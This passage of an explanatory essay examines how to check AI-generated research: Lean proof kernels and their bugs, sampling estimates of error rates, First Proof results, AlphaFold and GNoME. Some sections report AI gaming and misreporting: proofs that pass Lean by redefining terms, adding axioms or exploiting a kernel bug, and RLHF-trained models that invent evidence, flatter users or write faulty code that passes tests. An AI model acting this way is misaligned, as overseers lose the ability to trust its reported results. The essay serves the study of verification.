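example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The text between the colon and the `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Lean defines whole numbers by counting up from zero, so 1 is the number after 0 and 2 is the number after 1. It defines addition by two rules: adding 0 changes nothing, and adding the number after *m* gives the number after the result of adding *m*. By these rules, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. Since 1 + 0 is 1, that number is 2. Both sides are the same, so reflexivity proves the statement. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the sides differ and Lean rejects the proof.

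Longer proofs work by combining shorter ones. Lean treats a proof of "if *A*, then *B*" as a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*:

```lean
example (A B : Prop) (f : A → B) (x : A) : B := f x
```

Suppose *f* is a proof that if it is raining, the street is wet, and *x* is a proof that it is raining. Then the expression `f x`, called a proof term, is a proof that the street is wet. A proof term for a research theorem may be enormous, but a program can check it by confirming that each part fits the next.

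Lean checks proofs with its kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Everything else, including the AI model that wrote the proof, can be full of mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel will reject a bad proof term wherever it came from. Designers of proof assistants therefore keep kernels small enough for people to inspect. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines, according to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*.

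People can also write a second kernel and compare the results. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one and can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A false proof would have to get past both programs, which is unlikely unless they share a mistake or someone designs the proof to exploit a different mistake in each.

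This possibility became less remote in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. He had produced the disproof with the help of AI, and it exploited a bug in the official kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could prove any statement. The developers published a fix an hour after he reported the bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this bug but had a different one, since fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that a single proof could exploit both.

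Mathematicians would have looked closely at a sudden disproof of the Collatz conjecture before believing it, but they would have been less suspicious of a false proof of a theorem they expected to be true. Once the kernel is corrected, however, anyone who has kept the proof file can easily recheck it, whereas a journal that discovers a careless referee has to find another and start again.

### What a passing check leaves open

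People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and small differences are easy to miss. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a theorem about a different operation from the one in the textbook. Even famous results can have problems of this kind. Anders Hansen's team found a mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code.

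A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes. An expert would notice this problem immediately, but might miss it in a theorem with 12 technical conditions, two of which can never hold together.

When Gonthier formalised the four-colour theorem, he had to consider whether readers could tell that his formal statement meant the same as the familiar theorem. His first version of the statement was two lines long but depended on about 5,000 lines of definitions, some of them obscure. A sceptic could skip the proof but would have had to read all the definitions. Gonthier therefore proved a second version that rests on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines describing the real numbers, few enough for a mathematician to read in an afternoon.

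The proof may also rely on added assumptions. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step. The editor shows check marks beside a finished theorem even if an earlier theorem it uses contains a `sorry`, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. A separate command lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including these gaps. Three axioms are standard in Lean's logic, and a reader should ask about any others. If an author has added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, a proof that uses it establishes its theorem only if the hypothesis is true.

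No check can establish that a theorem is new or matters to anyone. Lean accepts a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 as readily as a proof of the four-colour theorem. It also accepts unreadable proofs, and a public leaderboard run by its developers accepts any correct solution, however badly written. A laboratory that describes a result as "verified in Lean" has therefore answered the important question of whether the proof is correct, but readers must still judge whether the result is new or important and whether its proof is readable.

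### Guarding against altered statements

The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model trained to pass the check may find a way to pass without proving the theorem. For example, the file could redefine a word in the statement, add a convenient axiom or interfere with the computer doing the checking.

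Lean's developers offer a program called comparator for such cases. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in one file, and the person who proves it supplies another. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. It then checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, users can add nanoda as a second kernel.

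The program is less useful if the challenge leaves part of the answer blank. Suppose the task is to fill in "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver could write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Every check would pass, although the solver would have learned nothing. The documentation gives this example and tells users to have another verifier, possibly a person, check such answers.

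Someone also has to write the trusted statements. In a December 2025 discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said a colleague wanted a separate file for every open problem in two existing collections. When somebody claimed a solution, anyone could paste it into the file and see at once whether it failed to compile, changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms. Writing these files would be a good use of experts' time, because they would need to agree on each statement only once, before anybody had a solution to defend.

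### From 11 years to 17 hours

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were formalizing proofs themselves. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results that an internal version of its Astra model had found on long-standing problems. People used the model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The subjects included how densely balls can fill high-dimensional spaces, how many operations a computer needs to calculate a quantity called the permanent, and a problem in lattice geometry that matters to cryptography.

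One of the ten extends a well-known puzzle about parties. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. With three possible relationships between each pair instead of two, it takes 17 people to guarantee three who all have the same relationship to one another. The new result shows that the number needed grows faster than any exponential as the number of possible relationships increases.

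OpenAI said the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), in a blog post, took this to be the cost per problem, which would make the total up to $20,000. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Neither figure appears to include the formalization. The company said it took responsibility for the correctness of all ten proofs, and it could do so with more confidence because it had Lean code for each.

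The Navier–Stokes proof came a month later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it, although OpenAI considers that model significantly less capable than the unreleased one that found the argument. If a weaker model can formalize what a stronger one discovers, outsiders may be able to check a laboratory's proofs without having its best system. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the rival mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also had Lean-verified proofs for their work on related equations.

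Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how long people would have needed. In 2005 two specialists had reckoned that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week. Cook supposed that a page of research would take 20 times as long. The paper has 166 pages, so the total would be

40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours,

or about 66 years of full-time work for one person.

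Cook concludes that the cost fell by a factor of about 10,000, which is probably far too high. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, when many agents may have been working in parallel. A reader of his post put the cost of computing at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source. At $100 an hour, Cook's 132,800 hours would cost about $13 million, so on these figures the saving would be roughly tenfold. The gain in speed is much more certain. Flyspeck took 11 years, whereas a mathematician who gets an answer in a day can use it to plan her next project.

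### Unread proofs

In 2003, if referees had given up on a proof and formalizing it would take 20 person-years, it was unverifiable for most purposes. Formalizing the same proof may now take only money and a few days or weeks of machine time. Once the proof assistant's kernel has accepted the proof, it is verified even if nobody has read it, and people can decide later whether understanding it is worth the effort. Many machine-written proofs that look unverifiable could therefore be verified if someone paid to formalize them.

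Formalization also makes it easier for other mathematicians to rely on a long proof, because a laboratory can give them a statement of a few dozen lines to read instead of the whole argument. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes, they then don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics.

Formalization cannot fix a proof with a gap that nobody knows how to fill, and Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture may have such a gap. A proof in a young field may also depend on hundreds of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, and people then have to read those definitions to know what the theorem states.

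### Why experiments have no equivalent

Proof assistants work so well because a theorem, unlike a claim about the world, follows entirely from its definitions and axioms. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, tried to use Lean in other sciences. An AI agent proposed a model and its assumptions, a scientist approved or rejected each assumption, and Lean checked the reasoning that followed.

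One of their problems concerns a box of 50 balls from which someone has drawn ten black ones. In a simpler version, 40 of the 50 balls were black at the start. If the person kept the ten balls out, 30 of the remaining 40 are black, so the probability that the next one is black is 75%. If she put each ball back, the probability is 80%. Lean can verify both calculations, but choosing between them requires knowing whether she put the balls back.

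Medvedev and colleagues gave two agents this kind of problem and three others, about fish in a lake, salted water and cooling coffee. Both agents solved all four correctly. The scientist had to read 16 to 97 lines for each answer, while the full proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines. That is a useful reduction in reading, but four exercises are too few to show that the method would work on real research, where the scientist may not know which assumptions are right.

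The method also can't turn observations into a proof of a general theory. A biologist who has seen a drug lower blood pressure in 1,000 patients cannot deduce that it will do so in the next one unless she adds an assumption about how similar the patients are. Lean can confirm that her conclusion follows from her data and assumptions, but it can't check whether a nurse misread the monitor, the sample was contaminated or the patients took their pills.

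## Estimating errors when there are too many results to check

When no program can check a collection of results and experts can't read all of them, the experts can check a sample and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Testing a fuse destroys it, so factory inspectors likewise test a few from each batch and judge the batch by those. The method also works for proofs, protein structures and crystals, but these differ from fuses in ways that can make the estimated number of errors far too low.

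### What a random sample can show

Suppose a fraction *p* of the results are wrong. If an expert checks *n* of them, chosen at random, the probability that every one turns out to be right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 10%, the chance of 60 clean checks in a row is about 0.2%, so an expert who gets 60 clean checks can be fairly sure that the rate is lower than that. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the answer is roughly

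*p* = 3/*n*.

If checking a random sample of 60 results finds no errors, the overall error rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of 60 would contain no errors less than one time in 20. Lowering the limit to 1% requires checking 300 results and finding no errors. If one of the 60 results is wrong, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%.

The size of the collection hardly matters. If the results to check are chosen at random, the same 60 checks support the same limit on the error rate for 700 manuscripts or 200 million structures.

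Experts seldom check a random sample of results. Kevin Buzzard, for example, looked at the October manuscripts closest to his own field. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that attempts open problems in bulk and uses an AI model's own assessments to help decide which outputs deserve human attention. That is a sensible way to find new theorems, but the error rate is probably lower among the most promising outputs than among the rest. An auditor who wants to estimate the error rate among the rest has to check some of those too.

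Random checks of pages within a proof also work badly. In the First Proof tests, mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have found but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI solutions often explained routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. If one page of a 12-page proof contains the fatal gap, a referee who reads three pages at random will miss it 75% of the time.

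The auditors also have to agree beforehand on what counts as wrong, or a laboratory can call every fault minor. Referees in that round of First Proof passed a solution with a gap, as needing only minor revisions, if a specialist could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the repair. The auditors also need a rule for correct proofs of the wrong statement. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes another system for open problems, records two responses that correctly solved an easier problem based on a misreading of the question.

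Finally, the 3/*n* rule assumes that experts notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 60 results puts the error rate below 10%, not 5%. The flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for 11 years, so half is not an unreasonably low figure.

### When one result rests on another

A faulty fuse doesn't make the next fuse faulty, but a theorem often uses earlier theorems. Suppose ten results form a chain in which each uses the one before, and each has a 95% chance that its own argument is sound. The last result has a valid proof only if all ten arguments are sound. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

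0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Suppose each of ten results depends on the one before it, and each argument is 95% reliable. On average, about 2.4 of the ten results will lack a valid proof, compared with 0.5 if the results were separate. For the last result in the chain to have a 95% chance of a valid proof, each argument would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

An ordinary review can easily miss errors inherited from earlier papers. An expert who reads the seventh paper in a chain will usually take the sixth as given, as mathematicians do with published theorems. Reviewers who do this will find faults in about 5% of the papers in such chains, although about 24% lack a valid proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which concerns the ten proofs OpenAI announced in August, argues that readers need to know which arguments the reviewers reconstructed and which results they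 accepted from the literature. Without that, it warns, a set of favourable reports can give "a misleading impression of closure".

An error in one proof can also undermine another that relies on it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an answer to a First Proof problem by Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. The answer contained two proofs. The first had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second relied on the first. Later errors were liable to distract an AI checker, so the researchers removed the second proof to test whether the checker could find the original error.

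The October release contained dependencies of this kind. One sign error invalidated three manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. An auditor therefore needs to know which results depend on which. Suppose she checks 60 results in six groups of ten, where each group relies on a single lemma. If the lemmas are the main source of error, she has effectively tested only six things. Even if she finds no errors, a rate of up to 39% remains plausible (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few checks). She would learn much more by checking one result from each of 60 groups.

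*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that in automated research, mistakes made early in producing a paper can grow at later stages. For example, a program may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. The tables, text and conclusions will then all describe an experiment that nobody performed, and a reviewer who sees only the finished paper may find it consistent.

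### Counting the failed attempts

Laboratories usually filter results before releasing them. Outsiders can't work out how many errors get through the filter unless they know how many attempts failed.

Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, about as many as OpenAI's model did before the October release, and writes a plausible solution to each, of which 300 are correct. The laboratory's internal check passes 95% of the correct solutions and 2% of the incorrect ones, and the laboratory publishes whatever passes.

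| | Attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Real solutions | 300 | 285 |
| False solutions | 3,700 | 74 |
| Total | 4,000 | 359 |

About 21% of the published results (74 of 359) are wrong. The laboratory could truthfully announce that its check catches 98% of false solutions, and many readers would conclude that about 2% of the published results are wrong.

As with trials of implausible treatments, the false candidates far outnumber the real ones. If the model had attempted only 1,000 problems and solved the same 300, just 14 false solutions would have passed, and fewer than 5% of the published results would be wrong. If it had attempted the original number of problems but declined to answer half of those it couldn't solve, 37 false solutions would have passed instead of 74, and the share of errors would have fallen to about 11%.

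Some real checks let through more errors. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix 500 real software problems. In one setting, 421 submissions passed the initial check, but a stricter, mechanical check found that 122 of them (29%) violated the formal specification. This lowered the success rate from 84.2% to 59.8%.

The crucial number in the example is the 2%, which is hard to measure because experts must first identify a set of false solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a set of 94 solutions, 35 valid and 59 invalid, to test AI checkers. Suppose a checker rejected all 59 invalid ones. By the 3/*n* rule, it might still pass up to 5% of false solutions, even if those 59 were a fair sample of the errors that occur in use. At that rate, it would pass 185 of the 3,700 false solutions in the example, and about 39% of the published results would be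 wrong. A perfect score on the largest test that experts can prepare may therefore leave a great deal of doubt about a mass release.

A second check would help a lot if it made different mistakes from the first. With the same pass rates, it would let through one or two of the 74 false solutions and 271 of the 285 real ones, so fewer than 1% of the published results would be wrong. But if the second checker is a copy of the same model, it may accept all 74 again. The figures also hold only if the model has not learned to write false proofs that pass.

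Failed attempts are useful in themselves. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which chemists trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of new crystals.

### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

OpenAI's entry in the first round of First Proof shows how a laboratory's confidence in a small batch of answers compared with expert opinion. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten problems from their own research in *First Proof*. They kept their answers, each about five pages or less, encrypted until 13 February. When they tested public models, the best answers to two of the ten problems were essentially correct. One of these gave a numerical method faster than that of Tamara Kolda, who had set the problem, though she later found the answer's main idea in an existing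 paper.

OpenAI published ten attempts by an unreleased model on 14 February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned one of the six. By 20 February, OpenAI had concluded that its answer to problem 2 was wrong. It still thought its answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably right, and several others were under review.

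Problem 2 asks for a single mathematical object that works in every case. In the organisers' tests, public models sometimes found a different object for each case, which is much easier and already known. A referee who reads quickly could check that each object works and miss that the problem asks for a single one. OpenAI's answer may have failed for another reason.

One error among six confident claims is a rate of 17%, but with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 64%. No panel of referees confirmed the other five claims, because the first round had no formal grading and relied on discussion among mathematicians. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet. Together, the AI systems had solved at least six of the ten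 problems.

Five out of ten also doesn't measure the model's chance of solving such a problem on one try, because OpenAI tested different versions of the model during training, sometimes told it to retry a promising strategy and, for some problems, let people pick the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds on 20% of its tries has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A laboratory that can recognise the correct answer will therefore look much more reliable than its model, but without that ability it will publish a wrong answer 80% of the time.

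Systems that withhold answers raise a similar problem. *RMA* (2026) had experts assess First Proof solutions without knowing which system had written them. It had no solutions from Aletheia for four of the ten problems. It counts these as failures when it compares how many problems each system solved, but leaves them out when it judges the solutions themselves. Readers need the first figure to judge what the system can do and the second to decide whether to trust a published proof.

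The third round, in October, penalised wrong answers to give systems a reason not to answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the score therefore accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. Two or three referees graded each submission, and a solution passed if its average score for correctness was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Anthropic's Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems.

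| System | Submitted | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 |

Referees passed 23 of the 45 submissions, so even with a penalty for errors, a submitted proof was about as likely to fail as to pass. Siege chose to answer five problems and got three right. That 60% success rate is no better than GPT-6 Astra's on all ten, but five answers are too few to judge whether Siege declined the right problems. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten right, but with so few problems, the 95% interval for its true success rate still includes 56%.

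### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A producer can make unchecked results much more useful by indicating which parts are likely to be wrong. AlphaFold's database does this for its 200 million predicted protein structures. It gives each amino acid in a protein's chain a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence, while scores below 50 often mark stretches of the chain that have no fixed shape. A separate measure estimates how accurately the program has placed one part of the protein relative to another, because two well-predicted halves may still meet at the wrong angle.

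In 2021 DeepMind reported that 58% of the amino acids in human proteins had a confidence score above 70, and 36% scored above 90. A biologist could therefore see at once that much of the collection was doubtful.

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures determined by experiment. They measured the errors in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

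| AlphaFold's score | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error above 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The score works well as a ranking, since errors become larger and more common as it falls. But one in ten of the amino acids with the best scores was off by more than 2 ångströms. An error that size may not matter to someone who wants a protein's general shape, but a chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket could waste months because of it. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

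These percentages may not hold for the whole database. Scientists can compare a prediction with an experiment only if somebody has managed to do one, and they have studied some kinds of protein much more than others. Testing a random sample of the 200 million would give a fairer estimate, but many of those proteins would be very difficult to crystallize or photograph.

The October manuscripts had nothing like this score. Readers could see whether a paper had a Lean proof, but papers without one had no marks on the steps where the model's confidence was lowest. Such marks would be easy to add, but experts would have to test them against known errors before anyone relied on them.

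### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. A crystal is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. All 2.2 million looked stable when compared with the materials already known, but only about 381,000 still did after DeepMind also compared them with one another. Whether a crystal was classed as stable therefore depended on which other compounds it was compared with, and the discovery of one more compound could show that several were unstable.

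DeepMind reported that more than 80% of the structures GNoME selected as stable passed a further test, which was itself a calculation based on quantum mechanics. Such a calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, as Bisht and colleagues point out, while an attempt to make the material can take months and its outcome still needs interpretation. DeepMind also said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. That is encouraging, but those 736 are a tiny fraction of the total, and chemists didn't choose them at random.

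The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024. They found no strikingly new compounds and little evidence that any were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them unpromising for most purposes. DeepMind stood by its claims and replied that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials.

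The two sides were partly measuring different errors. A crystal can be stable, as GNoME predicted, and still be a trivial variation on a known compound or impossible to use. Fewer than one in five of the predictions failed DeepMind's own test, but almost all of them failed to meet Cheetham and Seshadri's standard. Readers can interpret an error rate for such a collection only if they know which claim was in error.

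The A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported 41 new materials on the same day. It had tried to make 58 compounds, chosen with the help of DeepMind's data. Its software identified the products from their X-ray scattering patterns. In 2024 a group that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reviewed every claimed success and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

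The predictions put each element in its own fixed position, but in many real crystals two elements share the same positions at random. The critics' main objection was that they thought about two-thirds of the claimed materials were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew, which the software had mistaken for the ordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that people could analyse the X-ray data better than its software.

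Both the predictions and the check failed. One program judged all the products, so the 41 successes were not independent pieces of evidence, and a flaw in the program could affect most of them at once. Sending a few samples to an outside specialist before publication would probably have exposed the problem. If two-thirds of the claims are wrong, the chance that five chosen at random all pass a competent review is about 0.4%.

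The difficulty arose again in 2025, when Microsoft demonstrated MatterGen, a system that designs crystals, by making one of its proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the oxide was a disordered compound already in the system's training data.

### How long it would take to check everything

First Proof gives a rough idea of how much work a full check would take. In the second round, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours in total. Counting all the referees who read it, each solution took about 12 hours, or roughly an hour a page for a 12-page solution.

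Suppose that each of the 372 families in the October release needs 100 hours, which at that rate would cover about 100 pages. The total is

372 × 100 = 37,200 hours.

Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year works 1,840 hours, so the job would take about 20 working years. The 100 hours per family is an assumption, and the total would be about six years at 30 hours or about 61 at 300.

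Formal proofs would reduce the work. If 127 families have a Lean proof and an expert needs only ten hours to confirm that each formal statement expresses the intended claim, the total falls to about 14 years. Counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with one case where it fails, may also be quick to check. Leech and colleagues count 78 of them among the 372 problems. A second independent reader for every unformalized proof would add over 13 years.

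If 372 specialists each gave two and a half weeks, they could finish twenty years of work within a season. But the work can't go to whoever is free, because an expert on prime numbers may be unable to check results on fluid flow, and in a narrow subject the same three people may have to read everything.

Money is less of an obstacle. At $100 an hour the full check would cost $3.7 million, and OpenAI had spent "millions of dollars" on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. But producing answers is becoming so cheap that checking accounts for nearly all the cost. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems in the October round for $36, down from $117 for OpenAI's entry in the previous round. Thirty reviewers again met for two days, which on the same assumptions comes to nearly 11 hours, or about $1,070, per submission. The model's answers cost an average of $3.60 each.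 Kong and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote 100 research papers in 228 hours. A reviewer who spent only five hours on each paper would need 500 hours to read them all.

Checking a random 60 of the 372 families would take just over three working years and, if all 60 were sound, would put the error rate below about 5%. It would not show which of the remaining 312 were wrong. The laboratory should also pay for a full check of the results that many others depend on, starting with those that have no formal proof. The two unconfirmed results behind the claimed solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions would be among the first to check.

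## Whether success on checkable results justifies trust in the rest

A random sample can show a model's error rate only for results that experts can check. If a laboratory has other results that nobody can check, its main evidence about them may be that the same model was right about the ones that could be checked. People often reason this way. For example, a driver can't see into her fuel tank, but she trusts the gauge because the car has never run out of petrol when it showed half full. A model's track record supports its uncheckable results only if those results resemble the ones it got right.

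### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued for trusting computers whose workings nobody can follow. They started from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Under this theory, a woman with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her even if she doesn't know how vision works. Computational reliabilism extends this to simulations, so a scientist is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if she could never trace its steps.

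Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements;
- comparisons that show whether different models or assumptions lead to the same result;
- the past successes and failures of the methods it uses;
- the judgement of experts in the subject.

A weather model has all four. Forecasters compare its predictions with the weather every day, and rival models often agree. A machine's theory of ageing that no experiment could settle would have much less support. Other AI models might agree with it, but they may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts. The main reason to believe it would be the machine's track record in other subjects.

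Mo argues that when people trust a human expert whose reasoning they can't follow, they rely on more than her past success. An expert who gives unreliable explanations loses her reputation, colleagues can exclude her for misconduct, and anyone can ask her follow-up questions. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers may not describe how it reached its result. Mo proposes lighter checks for agents that people have verified extensively in a particular domain, and heavier ones when the same agents do something new. Under this proposal, an agent with a long record of correct proofs would still need heavier checks when it started working in biology.

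### Chess engines and a beaten Go program

Chess engines are the best example of justified trust without explanation. The last World Computer Chess Championship took place in October 2024, and Carter quotes its organizers, who saw no research value in making programs stronger when people already could not beat them. Each game gives a clear result within hours, and engines have played millions of games, mostly from the kinds of positions that grandmasters face in their own games.

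A strong record on checkable results can mislead, as the game of Go shows. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. The new program won more than 97% of their games by steering KataGo into unusual positions that it misjudged. The next year Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same kind of trick to win 14 games out of 15. KataGo's earlier victories were good evidence of its skill only in ordinary positions. People discovered the weakness because a game of Go ends with a score, but a similar weakness could go unnoticed in a program that produces theories no one can check.

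### Why the uncheckable results may be worse

Results are often hard to check for reasons that also make mistakes more likely. A long argument or a chain of dependent results has more places to fail. If a model gets 95% of five-step arguments right and is equally likely to go wrong at every step, almost two-thirds of its hundred-step arguments will contain a mistake. An expert who had checked only the short arguments would expect a mistake in one of every 20. She could correct for length if she knew how errors accumulate. Correcting for a new subject is harder, since the model may lack data or rely on ideas that don't apply there.

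A further difficulty would remain even if the model were equally able on every problem. One model might give the answer best supported by the information it has, while another might give the answer its checkers are most likely to accept. As long as the checkers are right, the two models give the same answers. A laboratory that initially thinks it equally likely to have either model should still think so after a thousand successes, because both would have produced them. Paul Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described a version of this problem in 2021.

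A laboratory can test whether a model has learned to give correct answers or just answers the checker accepts by using a checker it knows is wrong. For example, it could train the model with a judge who always makes a particular mistake, then see whether the model starts making it too.

### Models rewarded for looking right

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some kinds of mistakes, this process rewards answers that contain them.

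*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models harder to check. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program written by a model worked. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count the mistakes evaluators made about the models' outputs before and after RLHF. They trained one version of the question-answering model on general ratings of chatbots and another on ratings of answers to this kind of question.

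| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 percentage points |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. Some of the models' arguments used invented evidence. In programming, the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the students tried.

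Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later attributed much of this to major bugs. The training code cut stories to less than a tenth of their average length, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the story at all. When they supplied the full story in one of the experiments and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the predicted ratings. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original team replied that cutting inputs short is common, and that real evaluators often lack time to read a long source.

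The criticism makes the study weak evidence about ordinary training, but the flawed set-up is fairly close to an uncheckable problem. The model did not know the answer, the judge could not look it up, and the training kept rewarding whichever argument sounded best.

Later evidence supports the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%, but in one of the tests the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). A similar problem affected ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

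Rewarding only correct answers avoids this problem but can make a model's solutions harder to follow. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that after a model was trained this way on mathematics problems, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging its solutions. The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. They also trained it to play a "sneaky" role, earning rewards for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and used those solutions to improve the verifier. People became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones.

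*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) presents a promising way to make correct work readable, though the method reduced accuracy somewhat. The paper relied on grade-school math problems with known answers and left training with few or no known answers to future work. For an uncheckable problem, nobody would know which solutions to reward as honest.

### What AI research agents get wrong

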